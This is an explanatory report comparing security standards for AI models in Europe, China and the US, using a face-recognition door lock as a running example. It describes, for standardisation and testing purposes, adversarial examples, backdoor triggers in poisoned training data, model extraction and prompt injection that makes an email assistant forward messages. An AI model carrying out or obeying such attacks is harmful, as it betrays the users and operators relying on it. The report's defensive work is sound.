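# Security standards for AI models and smart products: what they require and how conformity can be tested

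## What does a security standard for an AI model have to specify?

A security standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes what a product must withstand and how a laboratory can check that it does. Manufacturers design products to meet the standard, laboratories test against it, and buyers and regulators rely on it when they cannot examine every product themselves. Locks and safes have had such standards for decades, but those for AI models are recent. An AI model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to example data so that it turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name. Because the model's behaviour comes from the examples and not from written rules, it is hard to define what makes a model secure and harder to test whether it is.

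The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019) contains an early official call for such standards. It was published by TC260, the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, which writes China's information security standards. The paper is dated October 2019. According to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, 29 companies and institutions compiled it, including Tsinghua University, Baidu and Huawei, and the committee formally released it that December.

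The committee reviewed China's existing standards and found no official security standard for what it called "AI itself". It had published standards for iris and fingerprint recognition and for personal data, and was drafting others for smart homes and vehicle electronics, but all of these dealt with applications or supporting fields. A company that put a model like those in fingerprint readers to a new use therefore had no standard to follow, and each new application committee would have to work out for itself what it means for a model to resist attack.

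TC260 recommended standardising "AI algorithm models and smart product security requirements and evaluation methods". "Algorithm model" is the Chinese term for an AI model, and a smart product is a connected device whose functions depend on one. In that sentence the committee gave only the quality and security of datasets as its reason, but elsewhere in the paper it put robustness first and said drafters should begin with security requirements for the model, then develop indicators, then write assessment rules. For products, it proposed an early start on smart door locks, smart speakers and automated customer service. It had already begun a standard in 2019 for door locks that open with a fingerprint, finger vein, iris, face, card or password, and it wanted to draw general lessons from that work. China's 2024 plan for AI standards has separate headings for model security, product security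 and security testing, according to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025).

The white paper set out a programme of work. It is easier to see what a single clause in such a standard must contain by looking at an older field.

### The four parts of a testable clause

The European standard EN 1303 covers lock cylinders, the part of a lock that takes the key. The 2005 edition, *Building hardware* (European Committee for Standardization [CEN], 2005), requires that the key not break under a torque of 2.5 newton metres and names the numbered test that applies the torque. Afterwards, the same key must still come out of the cylinder and operate it with no more than 1.5 newton metres. According to the standard, the tests are designed to keep "human influence on the test results to a minimum", so two laboratories testing the same cylinder should reach the same verdict.

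The clauses on attack have the same form and cover drilling, chiselling, twisting and pulling out the plug. Under the 2015 edition, a grade A cylinder must withstand 3 to 5 minutes of net drilling time and a grade B cylinder 5 to 10, according to Lockwiki's *EN 1303*. The chisel test consists of 30 blows for grade A and 40 for grade B, according to ASSA ABLOY's *Specification Manual*. The entry for the draft of the next edition in iTeh Standards' *Building hardware* also refers to a separate ISO standard for the drill bits.

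A clause of this kind has four parts. The threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. The requirement states what must hold, usually with the word "shall". The test method is a repeatable procedure for checking whether the requirement is met, and the acceptance criterion is the result that counts as a pass. A numerical criterion is called a pass mark. The table compares the drilling clause with an illustrative clause for a face-recognition model, which does not come from any published standard.

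| Part | Lock cylinder | Face-recognition model in a door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A burglar with a drill and a few minutes | A stranger who owns an identical lock to practise on, can wear printed spectacles and has ten tries at the door |
| Requirement | The cylinder shall resist drilling | The model shall not match a stranger to a resident |
| Test method | A tester drills with a specified bit and times the work | Testers make spectacles by a specified method and present them to the camera in fixed lighting |
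| Acceptance criterion | The cylinder holds for the minutes set for its grade | No more than a stated share of attempts produces a match |

Each security requirement needs a threat model, a test method and an acceptance criterion. "The lock shall be secure" can't be tested without a threat model, because any lock can be opened with enough time and equipment. Without a test method, two laboratories can examine the same model in good faith and reach different conclusions. Without an acceptance criterion, the test produces a measurement, but the buyer has to guess whether it is good enough.

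For AI models, drafters can take much of the first part from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy classifies attacks by whether they occur during training or use, and by whether the attacker wants to make the model unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or get private information out of it. For models that generate text or images, it adds a fourth goal, misuse. It also classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and knows. Attackers may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs, or they may only be able to send queries. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the model, in a black-box attack little or none, and grey-box attacks lie between.

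The threat model also has to specify how many queries an attacker can make. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. Even if a lock shuts down after five failed attempts, an attacker can buy the same lock and run the queries at home, so the threat model can't count only the attempts made at the victim's door. The taxonomy deliberately makes no recommendation on acceptance criteria, because how much risk to tolerate depends on the use.

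### Model, system and product

The tests in the right-hand column of the table apply to a model, but customers buy a larger product that contains the model. A standard has to state which of the two it covers.

In a front-door lock that opens when it recognises a resident's face, the AI model receives a camera image and returns a score for how closely the face matches the resident's. TC260 describes a trained model as a function, y = f(x), made up of the network's structure and the values of its parameters. The AI system is the model plus the software that captures the image, stores the resident's facial data, compares the score with a threshold, and communicates with a phone app. The smart product is the whole lock, including its camera, motor, bolt and casing.

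Each level has its own attacks. An attacker can target the model by manipulating the image it receives. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems overlook the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. A thief can attack the system without involving the model, by stealing the software key that the phone app uses to open the lock. An intruder could also lower the threshold, a kind of tampering that TC260 lists among the threats to biometric systems. A burglar can attack the product physically, for example by drilling through the lock.

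A buyer therefore learns little about the other two levels from a pass at one. A failure at one level is also a poor guide to the others, since the rest of a system can make up for a weak model. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) gives the example of a car whose vision model reads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. The car may still stop if its radar detects crossing traffic. Lohn concluded that resistance to attack is most likely to come from system-level defences like this.

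That is a serious argument for testing only the finished lock, but it has two weaknesses. First, another safeguard helps only if the attacker cannot defeat it too, and Lohn concedes that attackers can compromise several components or find the one on which the rest depend. Second, a supplier may sell one face-recognition model to twenty lock makers without knowing what each will build around it, and those makers need some statement about the model before they can design the rest of the lock. Standards for models and standards for products serve different purposes, so drafters need separate words for them. Common usage does not provide these words. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, use "model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, and likewise "AI system" and "AI application".

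### Attack and accident

The word "security" is also ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the translator of TC260's white paper used "security" wherever the choice was debatable. The committee's definition includes both senses, since it covers accidents as well as attacks, intrusions and illegal use.

"Robustness" is just as broad. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines it as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", as quoted by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Low sun on the camera, a new beard and a forged face all fall under that definition, but they need different tests because an attacker searches for the conditions that make the lock fail. A model may cope with thousands of random disturbances and still fail on one that somebody has chosen carefully, so good results on random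 disturbances are poor evidence of resistance to attack. The rest of this report deals with deliberate attack.

### The attacks on models

The most common attack on a model in use is evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change can be very small. Lohn took a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, and a standard image classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence. After Lohn made a series of changes that a person would hardly notice, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence.

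Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the model's parameters so that the finished model misbehaves. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers poisoned face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. A door lock with such a backdoor could recognise residents and turn strangers away, but open for anyone wearing the right sunglasses.

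In an extraction attack, an attacker queries a model and studies its answers. The attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the training data, establish whether a particular person's record was in that data (membership inference), or build a working copy of the model. An attacker who has a copy can also use it to prepare evasion attacks undisturbed.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive trusted instructions and untrusted material as one stream of text. An attacker types in text, or hides it in something the model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, injected text could make a model inside an email program forward messages to the attacker's inbox.

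Drafters who rely on the research literature alone could misjudge what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues report two cases. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, including masks, deepfakes, and photographs or videos of other people. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods that dominate research. A threat model limited to invisible pixel changes would have excluded nearly all of these attacks.

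### Why ordinary software testing does not settle the matter

AI models need more than the security testing that software makers have used for decades, mainly because a model's faults are harder to trace and correct. The number of possible inputs is a smaller part of the reason, since ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone can try. When an ordinary program fails a test, an engineer traces the failure to particular lines of code, corrects them, and can often show that the whole class of error has gone. A model's failure cannot be traced to particular lines because the fault lies in learned behaviour, which is spread over perhaps millions of parameters.

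The developer can add the misclassified image to the training data with its correct label and train the model again. Doing this systematically is called adversarial training, which Vassilev and colleagues count among the three families of defence against evasion that have held up. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive, and its protection depends on the strength of the attacks used in training. Correcting one error also leaves others that an attacker can exploit, and Lohn writes that even the best-trained models have "a seemingly infinite supply of these imperfections".

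In EN 1303, CEN requires that a lock cylinder not turn for the wrong key, and the laboratory tests the hardest case, the "next closest" key, which differs from the right one by a single step in a single position. The tester can identify such keys from the maker's coding system because a key has only a handful of positions and steps. Face images have far too many variants for this. If each pixel in a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels can stay as it is or move one shade up or down, there are 3 to the power of 10,000 variants, a number with more than 4,700 digits, and nobody can tell by inspection which is most likely to open the door. The tester has to search for it, so the result depends on how well the tester searches, which brings back the human influence that CEN had worked to remove from the lock standard.

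This matters because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger ones to break them. One team bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke thirteen published defences. Both teams tailored their attacks to each defence. Vassilev and colleagues also complain that, without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers cannot be compared.

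A drilling test also covers only the drill and the number of minutes specified in its clause. But burglars' tools change slowly enough that CEN could issue editions of its standard years apart, in 1998, 2005 and 2015. A clause for an AI model can be just as precise if it names one attack and one level of effort, but a pass remains good evidence only until somebody finds a better attack.

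## What do European and international standards require of a model?

European Union law requires some AI systems to be resistant to attack. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its most detailed duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as picking out faces in a crowd, sorting job applications or marking exams. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that already needs an outside check under the product laws listed in Annex I.

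### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk systems for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain that level throughout the system's life. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must cope as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, under cybersecurity. Researchers call resistance to these attacks "adversarial robustness", but their measurements are evidence for the Act's cybersecurity requirement, not its robustness requirement.

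Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must deal with:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components that the developer uses in training;
- adversarial examples, or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

Prompt injection is not on the list, but the Act describes evasion broadly enough to cover it, as inputs designed to make the model err.

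Paragraph 5 contains the requirement and part of the threat model, out of the four parts of a testable clause. It identifies the attacker and the attacker's goal, but not the attacker's knowledge, access or time. It has no test method or acceptance criterion. Paragraph 2 tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance, but does not mention cybersecurity.

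As is usual in EU product regulation, the law states the required result, and standards bodies work out the technical detail at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, the Commission will review the substance of each finished standard and submit it for citation in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Once cited, the text is a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

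The face-recognition door lock probably falls outside Article 15. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, and the Act's recitals exclude systems that confirm a person's identity only to unlock a device or give access to premises. The lock could still be high-risk as a regulated product if its face-recognition model counted as a safety component, but that is now less likely. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, narrowed the term to systems intended by their provider to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, which excludes functions that serve only convenience. A stadium camera that picks out banned supporters is high-risk, however, even though it may contain the same model as the lock.

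### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They said the standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the Act were late.

Systems already on sale can remain exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without further obligations or certification, as long as the design does not change. After a significant design change, the provider must comply in full. This rule could discourage providers from fixing weaknesses in old models, because a fix may require retraining, and the retraining may count as a significant design change.

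### Who checks the system

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, a company that sells exam-marking software checks its own quality management and technical documentation and then declares that the system conforms. Providers of biometric systems may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications that the Commission has adopted. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity.

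The progress of the standards therefore directly affects who checks the product. If no cited standard covers cybersecurity by December 2027, and the Commission has adopted no substitute, the maker of the stadium camera cannot carry out its own assessment. It will have to use a notified body, which will have no harmonised standard to assess the camera against.

For an AI system that is part of a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, even if the system is also on the Annex III list. The European Parliament and Council clarified that including a high-risk AI system in a product does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. Where product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

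Under the amending regulation, each outside body's designation will also refer to a list of codes for products, biometric uses and types of AI technology, and the body may assess only the systems that its codes cover. Bodies that already hold an approval under the product laws may, under certain conditions, assess AI in those products for 18 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission itself will be responsible for assessing systems that need an outside check and that its AI Office supervises.

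### ETSI's baseline for all AI systems

One European standard on AI security is already complete. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. The standard grew out of a voluntary British government code and covers any AI system intended for deployment, whether or not it is high-risk. It is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15. National standards bodies nevertheless had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

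ETSI addresses most of the 13 principles to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data and who may use it. One company can have several roles. The supplier of the door lock's face-recognition model is a developer. The lock maker is a system operator because it builds the model into the lock and maintains it, and it is also a developer if it adapts the model. The residents are end-users, whom the other groups must inform.

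| Phase | Principle | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | All three groups |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | All three groups |
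| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | All three groups |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected | Mostly operators |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches | Developers, operators |
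| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developers, operators |

Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "should" marks a recommendation and not a requirement. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to build AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but sets no limit on how strong the attack may be. If the provision covers every such attack, it is doubtful that any face-recognition model complies, but if it covers only some, surviving one weak attempt is enough. ETSI concedes in a later provision that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls.

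The testing provisions leave the same gap. Developers shall ensure that everything they release has "been tested as part of a security assessment process" (5.2.5-1), and operators shall test the system before they deploy it (5.2.5-2). Under principle 7, both shall also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a lock maker cannot rely on the supplier's report alone. The provisions only recommend using independent testers, sharing the findings with operators, checking whether outputs reveal the training data, and testing again after a major update.

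These provisions do not specify which attacks to run, what to measure or what result to reach, so an hour with one published attack would count as testing, as would a month of attacks tailored to the model. ETSI names data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference only as subjects for threat modelling. CEN's lock-cylinder standard refers to a numbered test, but ETSI lists no other document as necessary for applying EN 304 223. Its guidance on assessing conformance is in a companion document, TS 104 216.

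The standard's requirements for the developer's conduct are much easier to check. Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that buyers can verify that the model files are authentic. They shall record where public training data came from, because poisoning tends to be discovered only after training, if at all. If they give outsiders access to a model over the internet, they shall apply controls against attacks made through that access, such as a limit on the rate of queries. An assessor can judge whether each of these requirements is met by looking at records and settings, but cannot judge "withstand" that way.

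### The draft standard for Article 15(5)

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC are writing a standard to fill this gap for high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI sent a draft, prEN 18282, to national members in May 2026. The stated aim of the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), is to support Article 15(5), and an annex sets out how the text relates to the Act. Providers may also apply it to systems that are not high-risk, so the lock maker could use it voluntarily.

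The draft defines more fully the terms that the Act leaves open. Confidentiality attacks include reconstructing training data, membership inference and copying the model. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation, and it can exist before anyone attacks. Data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system retrieves while in use, which goes beyond the Act's reference to training data. CEN and CENELEC also define direct and indirect prompt injection.

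The definition of an adversarial example is narrower because it requires a "small perturbation" compared with a normal input. A mask or patterned spectacles may not count as small, and the masks and photographs that ID.me found people holding up to its cameras would be hard to fit under the definition. Such attacks fit the draft's definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A laboratory that tested only for small perturbations would miss them.

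The main clauses form a chain in which each step supplies the material for the next. For the door lock, a provider might work through it as follows:

1. Circumstances (clause 6): the lock faces an unlit street, and anyone can buy the same model in a shop. The assets to protect include the model and the residents' stored facial data.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): the model gives high match scores to some patterned spectacles.
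3. Threats (clause 8): a burglar practises on a purchased lock and prints a pair.
4. Risks (clause 9): the provider judges how likely this is and how much harm it would do, and decides whether to accept the risk.
5. Measures (clause 10): the provider chooses defences.

Clauses 11 and 12 cover testing and documentation. CEN and CENELEC do not set up a separate risk management system, and they leave conventional cybersecurity, such as protecting the servers, to other standards.

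The measures fall into the five types listed in Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Adversarial training would be a way to prevent the attack with printed spectacles, and an alarm for repeated near-matches would be a way to detect it. The lock could respond by asking for a code, and the maker could resolve the weakness by retraining the model and sending out an update. Control means limiting the consequences of attacks over time, for example by letting a face open only the outer door. In clause 10, CEN and CENELEC cover all five types for each of the five kinds of attack or weakness in the Act. They cover threats to generative models, including language models, in one undivided sub-clause of about a page.

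Clause 11 comes closer to a test method than anything in EN 304 223. It has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and model-exploitation testing, and for red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker and may combine methods. Other headings cover the points in the life cycle that trigger a test and the acceptance criteria. The adversarial testing section has sub-clauses on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and "attacker knowledge assumptions". These assumptions matter a great deal because a model that passes a black-box test may fail a white-box one.

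These headings are unlikely to cover a full set of procedures and pass marks, because the whole of clause 11 takes up less than four pages, against about twelve for the measures. The sub-clause on acceptance criteria shares one page with two other sub-clauses and the start of clause 12. That is enough space to tell providers to set and justify criteria, but not to fix figures for every kind of system, from cameras to exam-marking software. The draft also has no normative references, so applying it does not depend on a test method in any other standard.

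In the draft's introduction, CEN and CENELEC set out the principle that a provider can use an alternative to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. They also write that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the draft gives no guarantee against every attack. Both principles are reasonable in a field where defences keep failing. But they also mean that two providers of similar systems could follow the standard with different defences, and an assessor would have to judge their reasons. In the scope, the drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. The more fully clause 11 provides these criteria, the less will be left to the assessor's judgement.

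### How far the drafts have got

CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is behind schedule. According to its catalogue record, the draft was due to go out for enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment, by 27 August 2025, but it went out on 7 May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards institute. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from that month, still lists the standard as under development. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, less than eleven months before the Annex III duties begin, and the Commission's review comes after publication.

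The first edition may also contain errors that commenters have already pointed out. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry result is positive, and to leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. If prEN 18282 takes that route, the published requirements will largely match the May 2026 draft.

A related standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is further along. Its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the record for CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, and in July Luxembourg listed it among published standards. The June record still listed it as not harmonised. A provider cannot rely on the presumption of conformity until the standard is cited, even if the text is finished.

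Work on accuracy and robustness is at a much earlier stage. CEN and CENELEC had planned to cover both in one draft, prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to a standard on transparency. The record for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still carries the old title, though its summary describes transparency. Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of both. That leaves sixteen months to draft them, consult on them and have them cited before December 2027. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft contains requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a single accuracy figure for products as different as medical scanners and recruitment software.

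### International guidance and the American drafts

The closest international counterpart to prEN 18282 is ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. It describes threats specific to AI, their consequences over a system's life, and ways to detect and reduce them. ISO and IEC wrote it as guidance, so an organisation can use it to draw up a threat model but cannot be certified as meeting it. CEN and CENELEC adapted prEN 18282's definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090. In May 2026 they cited it as a draft international standard, the stage at which national members vote on a full text.

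In July 2026 the ISO/IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité. The published ones include the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, and a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, is in development. Companies can be certified under another published standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certified lock maker could still sell a lock that a stranger can open by wearing printed spectacles.

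The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 in federal law, and NIST's work on AI security builds on its general cybersecurity guidance. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on control overlays for AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security measures that federal agencies already use. NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. A face-recognition model would come under predictive AI.

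In December 2025 NIST followed this with a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. Both documents are for organisations that manage risk across many systems. They help a security team decide which controls to put around a model, but a laboratory could not use them to pass or fail the model itself.

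The table compares these documents with the standard for lock cylinders.

| Document | Requirement to resist attack | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1303, lock cylinders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Yes | Testing required, method left open | No |
| prEN 18282 (CEN and CENELEC) | Yes, in draft | Types of test, in draft | Short sub-clause on acceptance criteria, in draft |
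| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance only | No | No |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Controls and recommendations, in draft | No | No |

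## What do Chinese standards require, and how do they have it tested?

China has standards for AI models that include both security requirements and methods for assessing them, which is more than the European texts offer so far. One of them, issued by a provincial association rather than a national body, also contains a step-by-step attack test and a table of numerical grades. The standards are voluntary.

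The code before a Chinese standard's number shows its status. GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. Ministries issue standards for their own industries, with codes such as YD/T for telecommunications, and associations issue group standards, whose codes begin with T/.

### From the 2021 draft to the national standard

TC260 began to act on its 2019 recommendation with *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), a draft it completed for public comment on 27 July 2021. The draft contains guidelines for developers and procedures for assessing how susceptible an algorithm is to cyberattack, according to the introduction to the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Eighteen organisations drafted the text, including Tsinghua University,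 Huawei and the face-recognition software maker Megvii.

The final version is GB/T 42888-2023, *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023). China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued it on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. By then the drafting group had grown to 34 organisations, including SenseTime, another face-recognition company.

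The standard has separate chapters for algorithm technology and algorithm services. A technology provider develops and supplies an algorithm, while a service provider offers a service that uses one. The supplier of a door lock's face-recognition model is a technology provider, and a company that matched the residents' faces on its own servers would be a service provider. Each of these chapters sets out requirements and then assessment methods. Another chapter covers preparation, the assessment scheme, the assessment itself, the results and the report. Providers can use the standard to assess their own algorithms, and regulators can use it as a reference.

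SAMR and SAC added two annexes on recommendation services, which fill about 15 of the standard's 29 pages and have nothing to do with products like the lock. One sets requirements and the other gives assessment methods. Both are normative, so a provider of such a service has to meet them to conform. They cover five types of algorithm that supply information to internet users: those that generate content, personalise it, rank it, search or filter it, or make scheduling decisions. A Chinese regulation on recommendation services took effect in March 2022, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). That was seven months after TC260 completed its draft of the standard, so the drafters could align it with the finished regulation only later.

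The standard has about three pages of requirements and four of assessment methods for algorithm technology itself. These cover everything from design to retirement, which leaves too little space for an attack procedure for each kind of model. The standard also has no normative references, so it does not rely on a procedure published elsewhere.

### The attack test from Sichuan

Another national standard, GB/T 45225-2025, covers the evaluation of deep learning algorithms, models built from many-layered neural networks. Two of its measures concern attackers who send queries to a model. One is the average number of queries needed for a successful attack. The other is the degree of model theft, which testers measure by building a copy of the model, for example by training it on the original's answers, and counting how often the copy and the original give the same answer.

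Both measures reappear in *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms* (T/CSAS 0030-2025), a group standard by the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会) that took effect on 29 December 2025. A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group led the drafting. According to the association's drafting note (人工智算法安全评估规范 编制说明, 2025), the drafters consulted the structure and assessment process of GB/T 42888 and added detail for deep learning and large models. They treated GB/T 45225 as mainly a standard for assessing capability and added security to it.

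The association treats discriminative and generative algorithms separately. A discriminative algorithm sorts inputs into classes, as the lock's model does when it classifies a face as a resident's or not. A generative algorithm produces new material, such as text or images. A separate chapter covers the attack tests.

In the white-box test, the tester loads a set of test images and takes the loss function used in training, which measures how wrong an answer is. The tester calculates its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, then alters the images to raise it, runs them through the model and counts the errors. In the black-box test, the tester studies the interface, assembles a test set and uses rules of thumb or repeated queries to search for alterations that cause errors.

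The main result is the attack success rate, the number of successful attack samples divided by the number of samples tried. The association gives these example thresholds for its four levels:

| Measure | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (discriminative) | over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| Refusal rate (generative) | under 30% | 30% or more | 90% or more | 95% or more |
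| Degree of model theft (both) | over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| Average queries per successful attack (both) | under 5 | 5 or more | 10 or more | 30 or more |

The basic level is for low-risk uses, and the strict level is for uses such as national security and the military. Assessors are to set the thresholds for each application from users' needs or expert knowledge. No model can fail under the example table, because even one that every attack defeats qualifies as basic. The table provides a pass mark only when a buyer or regulator specifies the level a model must reach.

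### How much the grades mean

The test procedure does not name an attack, set a number of samples or limit how far the tester may alter an image. Two laboratories could therefore follow it and grade the same lock's model differently. One that made barely visible changes might succeed 4 per cent of the time and grade the model as strict, while one that allowed larger changes might succeed 60 per cent of the time and grade it as basic. The white-box steps also require the tester to use the loss function from training, which leaves less room to tailor an attack to a particular defence.

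The definition of an adversarial example narrows the test further. The association adapted it from GB/T 45225 and added a note that excludes changes people can plainly see, such as replacing the input outright. Printed spectacles are plainly visible, so a tester who follows the note could leave out one of the attacks most relevant to a face-recognition lock.

The query threshold is low even at the strict level, which requires only that a successful attack take 30 queries on average. A burglar with an identical lock to practise on could make that many in an evening, so a strict grade on this measure gives the lock's owner almost no protection.

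The theft measure does not work for a model with only two possible answers. The association describes it as the difference in performance between the copy and the original, but the formula measures how often their answers agree. Suppose the lock's model answers only "resident" or "stranger". A copy that answers at random will agree with it about half the time, which already puts the model in the basic level. The model would reach the strict level only if the copy disagreed with it at least 95 per cent of the time, and the thief could then reverse every answer to get a copy that agrees at least 95 per cent of the time. The thresholds make more sense for a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes, where random answers would agree about 0.1 per cent of the time.

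The way the association combines the measures is also a problem, because a model that is only standard on each measure could be rated strict overall. In the association's worked example, a text-generating model refuses 96 per cent of prohibited questions, and a copy agrees with it on 5 per cent of test inputs (the theft rate). The association scores these results as 96 and 95 and weights them equally, which gives an overall score of 95.5. The strict level requires only 75. A model with a refusal rate of 80 per cent and a theft rate of 20 per cent would be standard on each measure, but if it were scored in the same way, it would get 80 on both and be strict overall.

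Some of the requirements are more useful than the grades. Developers of discriminative models must use adversarial training and test with both white-box and black-box attacks. They must also keep a version-controlled library of attack tests and update it when new attacks appear. The assessor checks the library, its change history and the reports of exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. Updating the library lets the tests cover new attacks without a new edition of the standard, although the developer still chooses what goes into it.

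### Generative AI and prohibited content

For generative models, the Sichuan association requires tests of prompt injection and of jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Yet its example table grades these models by refusal rate instead of attack success rate. In the worked example, the test questions come from collections about prohibited content. The table has no measure of how often a model refuses harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

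National standards for generative AI also emphasize content. The main one is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services. It grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. That document names more than 30 risks, sets specific checks on training data and generated content, and gives guidelines on answering questions about Chinese history and the political system. According to CSET (2025), the May 2024 draft of the standard addressed some cybersecurity concerns but mainly aimed to stop models from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech, copyright infringement and criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

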